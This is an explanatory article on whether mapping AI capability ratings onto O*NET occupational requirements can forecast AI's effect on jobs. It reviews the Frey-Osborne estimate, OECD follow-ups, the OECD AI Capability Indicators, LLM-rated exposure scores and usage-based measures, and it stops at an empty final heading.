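# Can mapping AI capability scales onto occupational skill requirements forecast AI's labor-market impact?

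## What the forecast assumes, and how an earlier one fared

To estimate which jobs artificial intelligence could affect, AI capability mapping rates what AI systems can do and what each occupation demands of a worker on the same scales, then compares the two. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rated AI on nine scales of human ability in 2025, and in May 2026 it compared those ratings with the requirements of about 900 occupations. Whether such comparisons can forecast employment and wages is disputed.

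Governments want to forecast AI's effect on jobs because schooling and retraining take years. Quintini (2019), an OECD economist presenting earlier work on automation, framed the policy question as who will be most affected and how adult learning could help. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for each occupation to help jobseekers, counselors and education planners plan ahead. Fear of automation has also prompted congressional hearings at least twice, once over the computers of the 1950s and 1960s and again after 2013, when a statistic about American jobs became famous.

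### How O*NET describes a job

An occupation is a job category, such as economist or truck driver. A task is a piece of work that people in an occupation do. An ability is a general human capacity, such as language or vision, that tasks draw on. Much of the research takes all three from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 900 occupations. Its tasks for economists include compiling and analyzing data to forecast market trends, and studying the effects of new public policies. O*NET also has scores for abilities in a narrower sense (lasting attributes of a person), skills (capacities people develop) and knowledge (organized facts and principles).

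Each of these capabilities gets two scores. Importance, from 1 to 5, is how much the capability matters to the job. Level, from 0 to 7, is how much of it the job requires. Some people find the two hard to tell apart, according to O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*. Manual dexterity, for example, matters to both a fruit packer and a surgeon, but the surgeon needs a higher level of it. The examples marking the level scale, from lowest to highest, are screwing in a light bulb, quickly packing oranges into crates, and performing open-heart surgery.

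*Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) gives economists a level of 4.4 and an importance of 4.1 for a capability it does not name. According to O*NET's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the website converts both scores to a range of 0 to 100 because the two scales have different ranges. After conversion, the level is about 63 and the importance is about 78, so importance is the higher score even though its original number was lower.

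A comparison with AI depends mostly on the level score, which sets how good a system would have to be. The scores are human judgments about a typical job. For skills, O*NET averages the ratings of eight occupational analysts and marks the level as not relevant if six or more of them give the skill the lowest importance rating.

### From exposure to a forecast

Exposure is how much of an occupation's work AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Displacement is a fall in demand for workers because AI does their tasks. Complementarity means that AI makes workers more valuable because they still supply something it does not. A highly exposed occupation could see either outcome. For example, software that runs an economist's regressions might let a ministry hire fewer economists, or it might make each economist more valuable.

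A forecast here means a dated, checkable statement about employment or wages, such as "The number of bookkeepers in the United States will fall by a fifth between 2026 and 2031." A list of occupations ranked by exposure to AI is not a forecast, because no employment figure could contradict it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2008–18 do qualify, since they gave a number for each occupation that could be compared with actual employment in 2018.

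Getting from a capability map to a forecast takes four premises:

1. Researchers can rate AI's ability on a scale that means the same thing for people.
2. They can place a job's requirements on that scale.
3. Where AI reaches the required level, it can do the work.
4. What AI can do will change employment or wages in a predictable direction and by a predictable time.

A study can get one of these right and another wrong, and the best-known attempt of the past fifteen years had trouble with several.

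### The 47% estimate

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how susceptible American jobs were to computers and robots. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labeled each one 1 or 0, rather than rating machines on a scale. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do every one of its tasks, given enough data. They chose occupations they felt sure about.

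That left 632 occupations without a label. To fill them in, Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET variables, eight of them capabilities and the ninth a measure of how often the job involves cramped spaces. The nine stood for three kinds of work that they expected machines to find hard for another decade or two: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. A classifier, meaning a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones, then worked out how the labels varied with the nine scores. For each occupation it produced a number *f* and turned it into a probability:

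P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as *f* grows. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk. These occupations held 47% of US employment, while those between 0.3 and 0.7 held 19% and those below 0.3 held 33%.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and predicting the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. It scored about 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That is good evidence that the labels were consistent with the O*NET scores, but no evidence that they were correct. Frey and Osborne concede that whether an occupation is truly automatable can "be judged only once an occupation is computerised". Some individual results look odd. Judges, labeled 0, were given a probability of 0.40, judicial law clerks, labeled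 1, were given 0.41, and economists, labeled 0, were given 0.43. Frey and Osborne treat such cases as the classifier correcting noisy labels, but it is at least as plausible that nine variables are too few to tell a judge from a clerk.

The paper's view of what would be hard for machines has also aged badly. It gave writers and authors a probability of 0.038 and developers of software applications 0.042, and it noted that chat programs had so far failed to pass for human even in plain text. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer and act through language, now write both prose and code. People who knew the machines well made this mistake, which falls under premise 1, the rating of the machines.

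Was the 47% a forecast at all? Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to forecast" changes in the mix of occupations, and their horizon was an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". The simple economic model in the paper actually has room for both displacement and complementarity:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Here Q is output, L_S is labor in tasks that computers can do, L_NS is labor in tasks they cannot, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers add directly to L_S, so they can replace that labor unit for unit. More computers also raise what an extra hour of L_NS produces, an effect called complementarity. The 47% reflects only replacement, but readers took the figure to mean more than that. Looking back in 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics described the claim as one about jobs at risk between 2010 and 2030, which are much firmer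 dates than "perhaps a decade or two".

### Why other researchers got 9% and 14%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept Frey and Osborne's probabilities and changed what they attached them to. Their data came from the Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC, in which individual workers report what they do on the job. The survey gave only broad occupation codes, so each American respondent matched several of the 2013 probabilities. The procedure for dealing with this went in a loop:

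- Give each respondent all the probabilities that might apply.
- Fit a regression that predicts the probability from the respondent's tasks, along with education, income, firm size and other traits.
- Put more weight on the candidate probabilities that lie closest to the prediction, and fit the regression again.
- Stop when the weights settle.

Arntz and colleagues estimated a probability of automation for each worker, whereas Frey and Osborne had estimated one for each occupation. Arntz and colleagues then applied the fitted relationship to workers in 20 other countries. Using the same 70% threshold, they found that 9% of American workers were at high risk. The average across all 21 countries was also 9%, with Korea at 6% and Austria at 12%.

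Bookkeeping shows how the estimate could fall so far. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, so every such clerk counted toward the 47%. But in another US survey that Arntz and colleagues consulted, only 24% of these clerks worked without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. Among retail salespeople, whose probability was 0.92, only 4% did. When the score is based on what each person does, many people in "high-risk" occupations fall below the high-risk threshold.

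The cut-off magnifies the effect. If 100 workers are in an occupation with a score of 0.75, the occupation method classes all of them as high risk. If scores based on their own tasks put 60 of them at 0.65 and 40 at 0.90, the average is still 0.75, but only 40 are classed as high risk.

Some of the drop from 47% to 9% is probably a statistical artifact. A regression's predictions cluster closer to the middle than the scores it is fitted to, so fewer of them reach 0.7, whatever tasks workers do. The 9% is therefore a second estimate with its own bias, not a correction of the 47%.

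In *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), Nedelkoska and Quintini tried to stay closer to the original study. They used the Canadian part of the survey, where, as Quintini explained, the occupation codes were detailed enough to identify the occupations the Oxford group had labeled. They looked for survey questions that matched the original bottlenecks and used the Canadian results to predict the risk for jobs elsewhere. Their average across countries was 14%. The figure to compare with the original 47% is the one for the United States alone, which was 10% according to Hyee, writing for the OECD. This is close to the 9% from the 2016 study, despite the better matching of occupations, which suggests that the 2016 study's coarse codes did not cause its lower estimate.

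All three estimates rely on the same 2013 expert judgments about what machines can do. They differ in premise 2, how a job's requirements are placed on a scale. This can be done with one profile for everyone who shares a job title or with a separate profile for each person. O*NET offers only one profile per title, so any capability map built on it misses differences among workers with the same title. Premise 3 also matters, because AI may be able to do part of a job without being able to do all of it. A later OECD working paper, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, found that even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18 to 27% of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable.

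### What happened to the high-risk jobs

In their 2021 working paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez compared the 2018 risk estimates, which rest on survey data from 2012, with employment growth in 21 countries up to 2019. Earlier studies could not check outcomes. Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the other half.

In its brief on the paper, issued under the same title, the OECD calls the risk estimates good predictors of employment growth by occupation. They did not predict growth in countries' total employment, which rose in all 21 countries, by between 3.3% (Finland) and 23.5% (Ireland), and rose no more slowly where more jobs were at risk. There was some sign that productivity rose faster in the countries with more jobs at risk. If so, lower prices may have raised demand enough to make up for the labor saved.

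The averages also hide large errors for some occupations. Food preparation assistants ranked highest for risk, with half of their jobs at high risk, yet their employment grew second-fastest of the 38 occupational groups. Employment fell most, by 13.5%, in a residual group of clerical workers that ranked only fifteenth for risk.

Even the gap between 6% and 18% is weaker support than it looks. In 2012 the riskier half of occupations employed 74% of workers with little education and 13% of highly educated workers. Ranking jobs by schooling alone would have put many of the same occupations at the top and might have done about as well, without any theory of automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also notes that older technologies, such as online shopping and self-service, were still reducing some of these jobs, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of AI and newer robots. The bureau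 found little sign that losses had sped up, compared with the trend since 1999, in the occupations that writers on automation name most often.

These results bear on premise 4, the step from what machines can do to what happens in the labor market. The ranking correctly predicted, on average, which occupations would grow more slowly, but not by how much or when. As a forecast of net job losses, the 14% would have been wrong in every country studied. Arntz and colleagues had given the reasons in advance: firms adopt technology slowly, workers shift to other tasks, and cheaper output can raise demand. In the bureau's example, partly automated warehouses could lower retail prices and expand online shopping until the industry needs more warehouse workers in total, even though each warehouse needs fewer. The gain in jobs would last only as long as demand kept growing.

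Frey and Osborne's two-decade forecast period does not end until 2033, and the employment figures stop in 2019, before large language models had reached most workplaces. Only data from after 2022 can test forecasts based on exposure to these models.

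## Comparing AI's abilities with the abilities a job requires

Frey and Osborne gave each occupation they labeled a yes or no for whether it could be automated. Later researchers separately assessed how closely AI relates to each human ability and how heavily each job relies on that ability.

Several later studies adapt an index of this kind by Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021). In a presentation of the method, Seamans (2024) listed its ingredients as 10 AI applications, 52 O*NET abilities and about 800 occupations. The applications include language modeling, speech recognition and image generation. Crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, rated how relevant each application is to each ability, and O*NET supplied the weight of each ability in each occupation. The index is a weighted average:

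A_j = Σ_i x_ij

AIOE_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk)

Here x_ij is the crowd workers' rating of application i for ability j, and A_j is the sum of those ratings over all ten applications. L_jk and I_jk are the O*NET level and importance of ability j in occupation k.

Felten and colleagues use the level of each ability a job requires as a weight, whereas comparing AI with workers requires treating that level as a threshold AI must meet. For example, an invented job might need only two abilities. Written comprehension has an AI score of 8, a level of 4 and an importance of 4, while manual dexterity has 2 for all three. Weighting each AI score by level times importance gives an index of (8 × 16 + 2 × 4) / (16 + 4) = 6.8. If the job starts to require reading at level 6, it becomes harder for AI to do, but the index rises to about 7.1 because more of the weight falls on the ability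 with the higher AI score.

Tolan and colleagues (2021) linked benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score AI systems, to 14 cognitive abilities, and linked those abilities to work tasks. They used the amount of research activity around the benchmarks as their measure of AI, but a surge in papers may mean either that researchers are making progress on a problem or that they are stuck on it.

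Neither index sets a threshold at which AI is good enough for a job. A high score means only that AI is relevant to the job, and doesn't distinguish between helping the worker and replacing them. The International Monetary Fund later tried to add this distinction to Felten's index.

### The OECD's nine scales

The AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD published on 3 June 2025, have nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that computer scientists solved long ago, such as keyword search. At level 5, AI can replicate every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

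The scales were developed over five years by a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. In late 2024 another 25 researchers reviewed them, some looking at the whole set and others only at the scales in their own field. Ideally each level would come with a test that both people and machines could take, but for many abilities no such test exists. The group used whatever evidence it could find, including competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the gaps with judgment. Some ratings therefore have much firmer support than others. For example, there are thousands of language tests but no comprehensive test of creativity.

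Economists had already broken jobs down into tasks, but the OECD gives two reasons for rating abilities instead. A modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, too many to give a clear picture of what AI can do. A single task also tends to require several abilities, and AI may be good at one and bad at another. Human abilities are few and change slowly, so the OECD expects scales based on them to remain usable as AI advances.

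The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

| Scale | AI's level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Logic-based planning programs |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | LLMs |
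| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs |
| Vision | 3 | Specialized vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and factory robots |

No single system has this profile. The experts rate LLMs at 2 for creativity, and *From PISA to AI*, an article introducing the indicators, rates them at 1 for problem solving. The combined profile meets the requirements of a job that needs level 3 in both language and creativity, but AlphaZero cannot write a letter and LLMs fall short on creativity. The OECD acknowledges that narrow abilities may be hard to combine in one general system.

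The rule for awarding a level is also inconsistent. The OECD's *Overview* requires "most aspects" of what a level describes, while *Constructing a framework* requires all of them. The experts placed LLMs on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language, because the models reasoned poorly, made things up and could not learn as they went. The experts gave them a 3 because they had most of the other features of that level, but under the stricter rule they would have received a 2.

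### Problem solving, level by level

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale, which the OECD sets out as follows:

1. Structured problems in exact terms, such as equations or logical constraints. Scheduling belongs here, and so does simple diagnosis from test results.
2. Problems stated in the usual concepts of a field such as engineering or medicine, including how a system will change over time.
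3. Problems described in everyday language, like the word problems in an exam, and social or ethical problems that someone has already spelled out.
4. Everyday common-sense problems, and some professional ones in medicine, law and journalism. The system has to notice the problem for itself in a complex social setting.
5. Unstructured problems that cut across several fields and involve social complexity, such as resolving a conflict or detecting bullying.

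Each higher level mostly requires the solver to find and formulate more of the problem, and the difficulty of the problem once formulated matters much less. Forbus and Kyllonen explain that the hardest remaining challenges for AI require common sense and social reasoning to identify a problem in an everyday situation and then structure it.

### From ratings to a gap

Comparing AI's abilities with those a job requires means rating both on the same scales. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* outlined a plan for this in 2025. Job experts would rate the ability levels required by a sample of occupations and tasks. AI-based techniques and statistical inference would extend those ratings to everything in O*NET and its European counterpart. The OECD would then calculate the gap between each requirement and AI's current level. The requirements for many jobs would therefore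 be inferred rather than rated by someone who knows the work. To check the inferred levels, experts could rate some jobs outside the sample and compare the results.

The *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) followed in November 2025 and included an "AI Catch-Up Index" linking the indicators to occupational data. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026), published on 26 May 2026, introduced the AI Capability Gap index. A low score means current AI is close to having the full set of abilities an occupation requires. The OECD intends the measure for assessing how AI may affect work over the next 5 to 10 years, but does not present the scores as predictions of job loss.

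Office and administrative support has the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). Production follows at 2.0, food preparation and serving at 2.5, and sales at 2.6. Legal occupations and teaching both have gaps of 5.8, and community and social service occupations have the largest, at 6.4. Among individual jobs, billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero. Chief executives, firefighters, psychiatrists and judges have some of the largest gaps.

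Production and food preparation have low scores even though AI reaches only level 2 in manipulation and robotic intelligence. A job can have a small gap because it requires little on each scale, whether or not anyone sells an affordable machine to do it.

The OECD's 2025 plan included a teaching example, the O*NET task of adapting methods and materials to students' varying needs and interests. The OECD tentatively judged that this task requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. Subtracting AI's levels from these gives the gaps, and the last column shows what the gaps would be if AI were one level higher on each scale.

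| Scale | Task requires | AI, November 2024 | Gap | Gap if AI gains a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 7 | 4 |

The sum of the gaps, 7, is an illustration, not a score on the OECD's index. It covers one demanding task and three of the nine scales.

An invented job that requires levels 4, 3 and 3 on the same scales has gaps of 1, 1 and 1. If AI gains one level on each scale, both sums fall by three, but the invented job's sum drops to zero while the teaching task still has a gap on every scale. A one-level gain can close all the gaps for many jobs at once. In the OECD's scenario, a gain of one level in AI's cognitive capabilities extends exposure from clerical work to computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences.

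This makes the map very sensitive to the ratings. A one-level difference determines whether mainly clerks are exposed or programmers and analysts are too, and the experts were unsure by about one level when they rated LLMs on language.

### Whether a level means the same thing everywhere

All nine ratings are 2 or 3, and the OECD says this is partly a product of how it built the scales. The experts listed the main steps in AI's development for each ability, then put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels, so AI's ratings were bound to be somewhere near the middle. *From PISA to AI* says that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales", but some of that distance comes from this design. The OECD responds that the top of each scale is human performance, which does not change when AI improves. That is a fair defense of level 5, but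 it gives no reason to think that the steps below are equal in size, and the OECD itself describes the levels as qualitatively different. If the experts had split level 4 of the language scale in two, the teaching task's language gap would have been 3 instead of 2, with no change in the abilities of either teachers or AI.

The scales are also inconsistent in whether they compare AI with an average person or an expert, which the OECD lists among the things to fix. Their levels may not match either. The experts expect hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to invent facts, to disappear at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge, which would do much to prevent it, appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD accepts that it may need to harmonize the two. Until it does, a two-level gap on one scale may not equal a two-level gap on another, so any total that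 combines them is hard to interpret.

Some abilities are also counted more than once. The social interaction scale draws on language, problem solving and having a body, all of which appear in other scales among the nine. GPT-4o rated no higher than level 2 for social interaction partly because it has no body. Answering customers by email doesn't require one, so the scale probably overstates the gap between GPT-4o's abilities and that job's requirements.

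People are also hard to place on the scales, as the teaching case shows. Level 5 in language includes picking up any language on the fly from a little data, and level 5 in social interaction includes an unlimited social memory. No teacher has either ability. Anyone who rates teaching at level 5 must therefore disregard parts of the level's description, and may disregard different parts from the experts who rate AI. This is a problem for premise 2 even if every AI rating is right.

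### Mathematics below, common sense above

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A literal reading of the problem-solving scale would put this at about level 2, since the problem is already stated in mathematical concepts. Detecting bullying, which many adults can do, is at level 5.

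The OECD can reply that it meant the levels to reflect how hard tasks are for AI. In one scenario from its 2025 plan, AI at the midpoint of the problem-solving scale helps find a treatment and a vaccine during a pandemic, while people handle the social and ethical questions. The OECD had therefore allowed for AI that is very good at science but poor with people. The idea that AI develops scientific ability before social ability has some support.

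The OECD's scale can put work of very different difficulty at the same level. An engineering student's textbook exercises and a research mathematician's life's work can both be at level 2, because both consist of problems in the field's own terms. In November 2024 the OECD rated AI at level 2, based on programs that plan deliveries and check designs for errors. The scale therefore showed no gap between AI and the mathematician's job almost two years before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. O*NET's levels avoid this flaw because they rank tasks by how hard they are for people, as in the light bulb and open-heart surgery examples. But AI does not improve in that order, so a scale that follows only one order of difficulty will misplace some jobs or some AI systems.

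### Ratings that age and jobs that change

The experts finished their ratings when OpenAI's o1 was available only as a preview. They judged o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. *From PISA to AI* said that the next edition would cover the stronger reasoning models of 2025, and promised an update in early 2026. In June 2026 the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page featured the new exposure measure but no new ratings. In July the OECD still called the indicators a beta version, with the first full version to come. Unless the OECD rated AI again without publishing the result, the "current AI" in the exposure measure of May 2026 was a year and a half old. For some abilities, the scenario in which AI gains a level may describe 2026 better than the main results do.

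Updating an out-of-date rating doesn't require changing the scales. Once experts agree that a 2 should be a 3, recalculating every occupation's gap is easy, but reaching that agreement is slow. The OECD planned a standing panel of experts with monthly surveys from 2026, and work on new tests for the poorly covered levels from 2027.

Job requirements are harder to keep current, and they vary from place to place. O*NET describes American jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that researchers elsewhere match O*NET data to international job categories. However, jobs with the same title can involve different work in different countries. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) addresses this by combining Felten's index with surveys of what workers do in 53 countries. The OECD's measure does not yet account for these differences, but Digital Watch's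 *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists country-level assessments among the measure's possible extensions.

Requirements also change over time, perhaps because of AI itself. Cantarella and colleagues examined how O*NET's scores changed between 2011 and 2025. To measure AI, they took each company's best score on each of 383 benchmarks and averaged across companies for every year from 2023 to 2025. They then scored how close each benchmark's description was in meaning to O*NET's definition of each ability, skill and area of knowledge. With this method, they didn't have to choose the relevant abilities in advance, a practice they criticize in the work of Felten and Tolan. But the method treats a score of 0.9 on an easy test like a score of 0.9 on a hard one, and similar descriptions don't guarantee that a test and a job demand the same proficiency.

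Cantarella and colleagues found that, within occupations, the required proficiency tended to have risen for the capabilities most exposed to AI. But the more exposed occupations came to require a narrower range of capabilities overall. The researchers interpret this as specialization, in which workers become more proficient in the capabilities that complement AI and use the others less. These findings are correlations. Because there are no benchmark scores from before 2023, the evidence for earlier years relies on a second measure, which tracks how much attention AI received in research and the news.

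If they are right, the gap between AI's level and the level a job requires can persist while AI takes over much of the job. Suppose clerks who answer letters need level 4 in language and AI is at level 3. AI then reaches level 4 and starts to answer the ordinary letters. The remaining clerks handle only the difficult ones, which require level 5. The gap is still one level, but the office has fewer clerks.

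## Measuring exposure task by task

In the office of letter-writing clerks, the language gap stays the same while AI takes over more of the letters. Rating tasks directly can capture this change, because routine and difficult replies can get different scores. It also tests premise 3 more closely, since raters judge whether AI can do a task without first identifying the abilities the task requires.

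Two of these methods predate ChatGPT. According to *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) wrote a rubric called Suitability for Machine Learning and hired people to apply it to 2,069 O*NET work activities. Webb (2020) used no raters and instead measured how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with that of job tasks. By this measure, well-paid occupations with highly educated workers are the most exposed. But a patent only shows that someone thought an invention was worth protecting, and the invention may not be able to do the job.

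### Does a language model halve the time?

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built on the machine-learning rubric but narrowed it to LLMs. For each task, they asked whether access to an LLM would cut the time a person needs by at least half, at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Each task gets one of three labels:

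- **E0:** an LLM does not halve the time, or it makes the work worse.
- **E1:** a chatbot such as ChatGPT is enough to halve the time.
- **E2:** a chatbot is not enough, but software built on top of it could halve the time.

The score for an occupation is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks with each label. E2 counts for half because someone still has to invest in the software. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound, α, which counts only E1, and an upper bound, ζ, which counts E2 in full.

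A hypothetical grants officer at a small charity has ten equally weighted tasks. A chatbot halves the time for three of them, such as drafting letters and summarizing applications. Software connected to the charity's accounts could do the same for four more, such as checking budgets. Neither helps with the other three, which involve visiting projects. For this job, α is 0.3, β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and ζ is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

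Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on the weight given to E2. Based on human ratings, it is 3% if only E1 counts and up to 49% if E2 also counts in full. Most of the headline exposure therefore depended on software that developers had yet to build.

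The human raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so they knew LLMs well but were less familiar with most of the occupations. GPT-4 also labeled the tasks. Its labels matched the humans' 65.6% of the time, and the correlation between their β scores was 0.59. Agreement on E1 alone was higher, at 80.8%, but each side gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who each picked 15% at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation for E1 was only 0.22. After a small change to the prompt, only 76% of GPT-4's labels stayed the same.

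### Helping with a task and taking it over

A task can pass the test of halving the time and still need a person for the rest, though Eloundou and colleagues found in their own trial labeling that an LLM could do the core of the work, or nearly all of it, in most tasks that passed. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) measured delegation separately by having two LLMs judge how much of each O*NET task a worker could give to an AI agent, meaning a system that uses software tools and carries out many steps by itself. By this measure, 35.2% of task time in world employment is at least partly delegable, but only 2.5% is fully delegable.

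Tasks that AI helps workers do faster aren't always tasks it can do alone, and vice versa. A radiologist can write a report faster with a model but must still read the images and sign the report. Chatbots did little to speed up reconciling a bank statement with a ledger, but an agent with access to both systems can do it from start to finish.

Across occupations, though, the delegation scores correlate at 0.93 with those from *GPTs are GPTs*. Asking whether AI can do the work unaided barely changes the order of jobs, but it greatly reduces the amount of work that counts. Treating a β of 0.5 as the loss of half a job therefore badly overstates what AI can do without a person.

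### When the rater is a language model

Many later studies reuse GPT-4's labels. The AI company Cohere (2026) objects that such scores describe particular systems at one moment and are poorly suited to policy questions. Rerunning the rubric with a newer model updates the scores but creates a new problem.

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, compared four models on the same rubric and task descriptions: the original GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The exposed share of the average job's tasks ran from 14% to 51%. The share of occupations at high risk varied even more, from 3% to 51%, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* Yin's own article, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives 14% to 51% as the share of highly exposed occupations, but the working paper's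 3.6-fold difference is in average exposure. For economists, GPT-4 put exposure at 10%, GPT-5 at just over 50% and Claude at 80%, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*

Some of this difference may reflect progress in AI, since a rater in 2025 had better AI to consider than GPT-4 did in 2023. But progress cannot explain why the three newer models agreed with one another on only 57 to 73% of task labels, or why Claude rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini much lower.

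The choice of rater also affects what economists conclude from employment data. In county-level estimates, the relationship between exposure and employment was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but positive and insignificant with another's. Yin and colleagues call the method circular because it uses the technology under study to measure that technology's reach. A model also has no special information about that reach, since most of its training text about AI was written before its release.

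In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) tried to make the method more reliable by averaging nine models' ratings of 44 tasks in each of 25 British occupational groups. The models ranked jobs fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, so Henseke and colleagues used only the ranks in their analysis. The averaged ranking was much more reliable than any single model's, although averaging cannot remove an error that all nine share.

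In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) gave the raters news reports and research abstracts about what AI can do. Raising a model's randomness setting from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of its labels without this evidence, but fewer than 1.6% with it. Where the two methods disagreed, human and LLM judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases. The evidence makes labels more stable and easier to check, but news about AI can be promotional, and labels that repeat promotional claims will be consistently wrong.

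*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a later paper by the same three authors, calibrated seven models to records of what people use Claude for. Its results differed most from GPT-4's 2023 labels on E2. The new index counted fewer exposed workers than the old one when E2 had half weight, and more when E2 had zero weight. Usage data cannot determine the right weight, because the weight reflects how much credit to give for software that does not exist yet. Calibration, pooling and evidence all help rank tasks, but none can produce a single correct number of exposed workers.

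### What people use AI for

Researchers can measure exposure from records of what people ask AI to do instead of guessing what it could do. For the first Anthropic Economic Index, Handa and colleagues took a million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 and had Claude match each one to an O*NET task. They counted a task as in use if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

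Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations. About 36% of occupations showed use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% showed use in at least three-quarters. Physical therapists showed use in exactly a quarter of their tasks, with conversations about research and patient education but none about hands-on treatment. Conversations are matched to tasks regardless of who the user is, so someone planning their own meals may count toward dietitians.

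These records support the 2023 labels. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), 68% of Claude use falls on E1 tasks, which make up about 15% of all tasks, while 3% falls on E0 tasks, which make up roughly half. The raters were good at predicting where people would find an LLM useful, though a conversation with Claude does not show that the work got done.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, tried to measure success as well, using 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2024. Their score for occupation *i* adds up its work activities *j*:

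a_i = Σ_j 1[f_j ≥ 0.0005] × c_j × s_j × w_ij

The bracket equals 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise. The completion rate, c_j, is how often Copilot finishes what the user wanted. The scope, s_j, is how often Copilot can handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The activity's weight in the occupation is w_ij.

Tomlinson and colleagues calculate the score twice, once for what the user is trying to do and once for what the AI does, and average the two. If someone asks how to fix a leaking tap, the user's activity is repair and the AI's is explaining. In 40% of conversations, the user's activities and the AI's did not overlap. Copilot could also help with a broader part of people's work than it could perform itself, which is another difference between assistance and replacement. The scores correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues,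 but the dispute over LLM raters applies here too, because GPT-4o matched the conversations to activities and LLMs judged completion and scope.

Usage records are also limited because the users are not a representative sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, examined the five rounds of Anthropic's index released up to February 2026. Computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4% of American jobs, yet their occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. A low score for cooks could mean that AI is no use to them or just that few of them use Claude at work.

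When Yin and Ogut replaced the consumer records with the enterprise ones, the estimated relationship between exposure and employment changed sign. Reweighting the scores to match the workforce shrank the estimate by 93% for Claude and 42% for Copilot. Reweighting corrects for differences in which occupations use AI, but not for which tasks people in those occupations use it for. The records also leave out workers who have already lost their jobs, so they are better evidence of AI assisting people than of AI replacing them.

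### Grading the finished work

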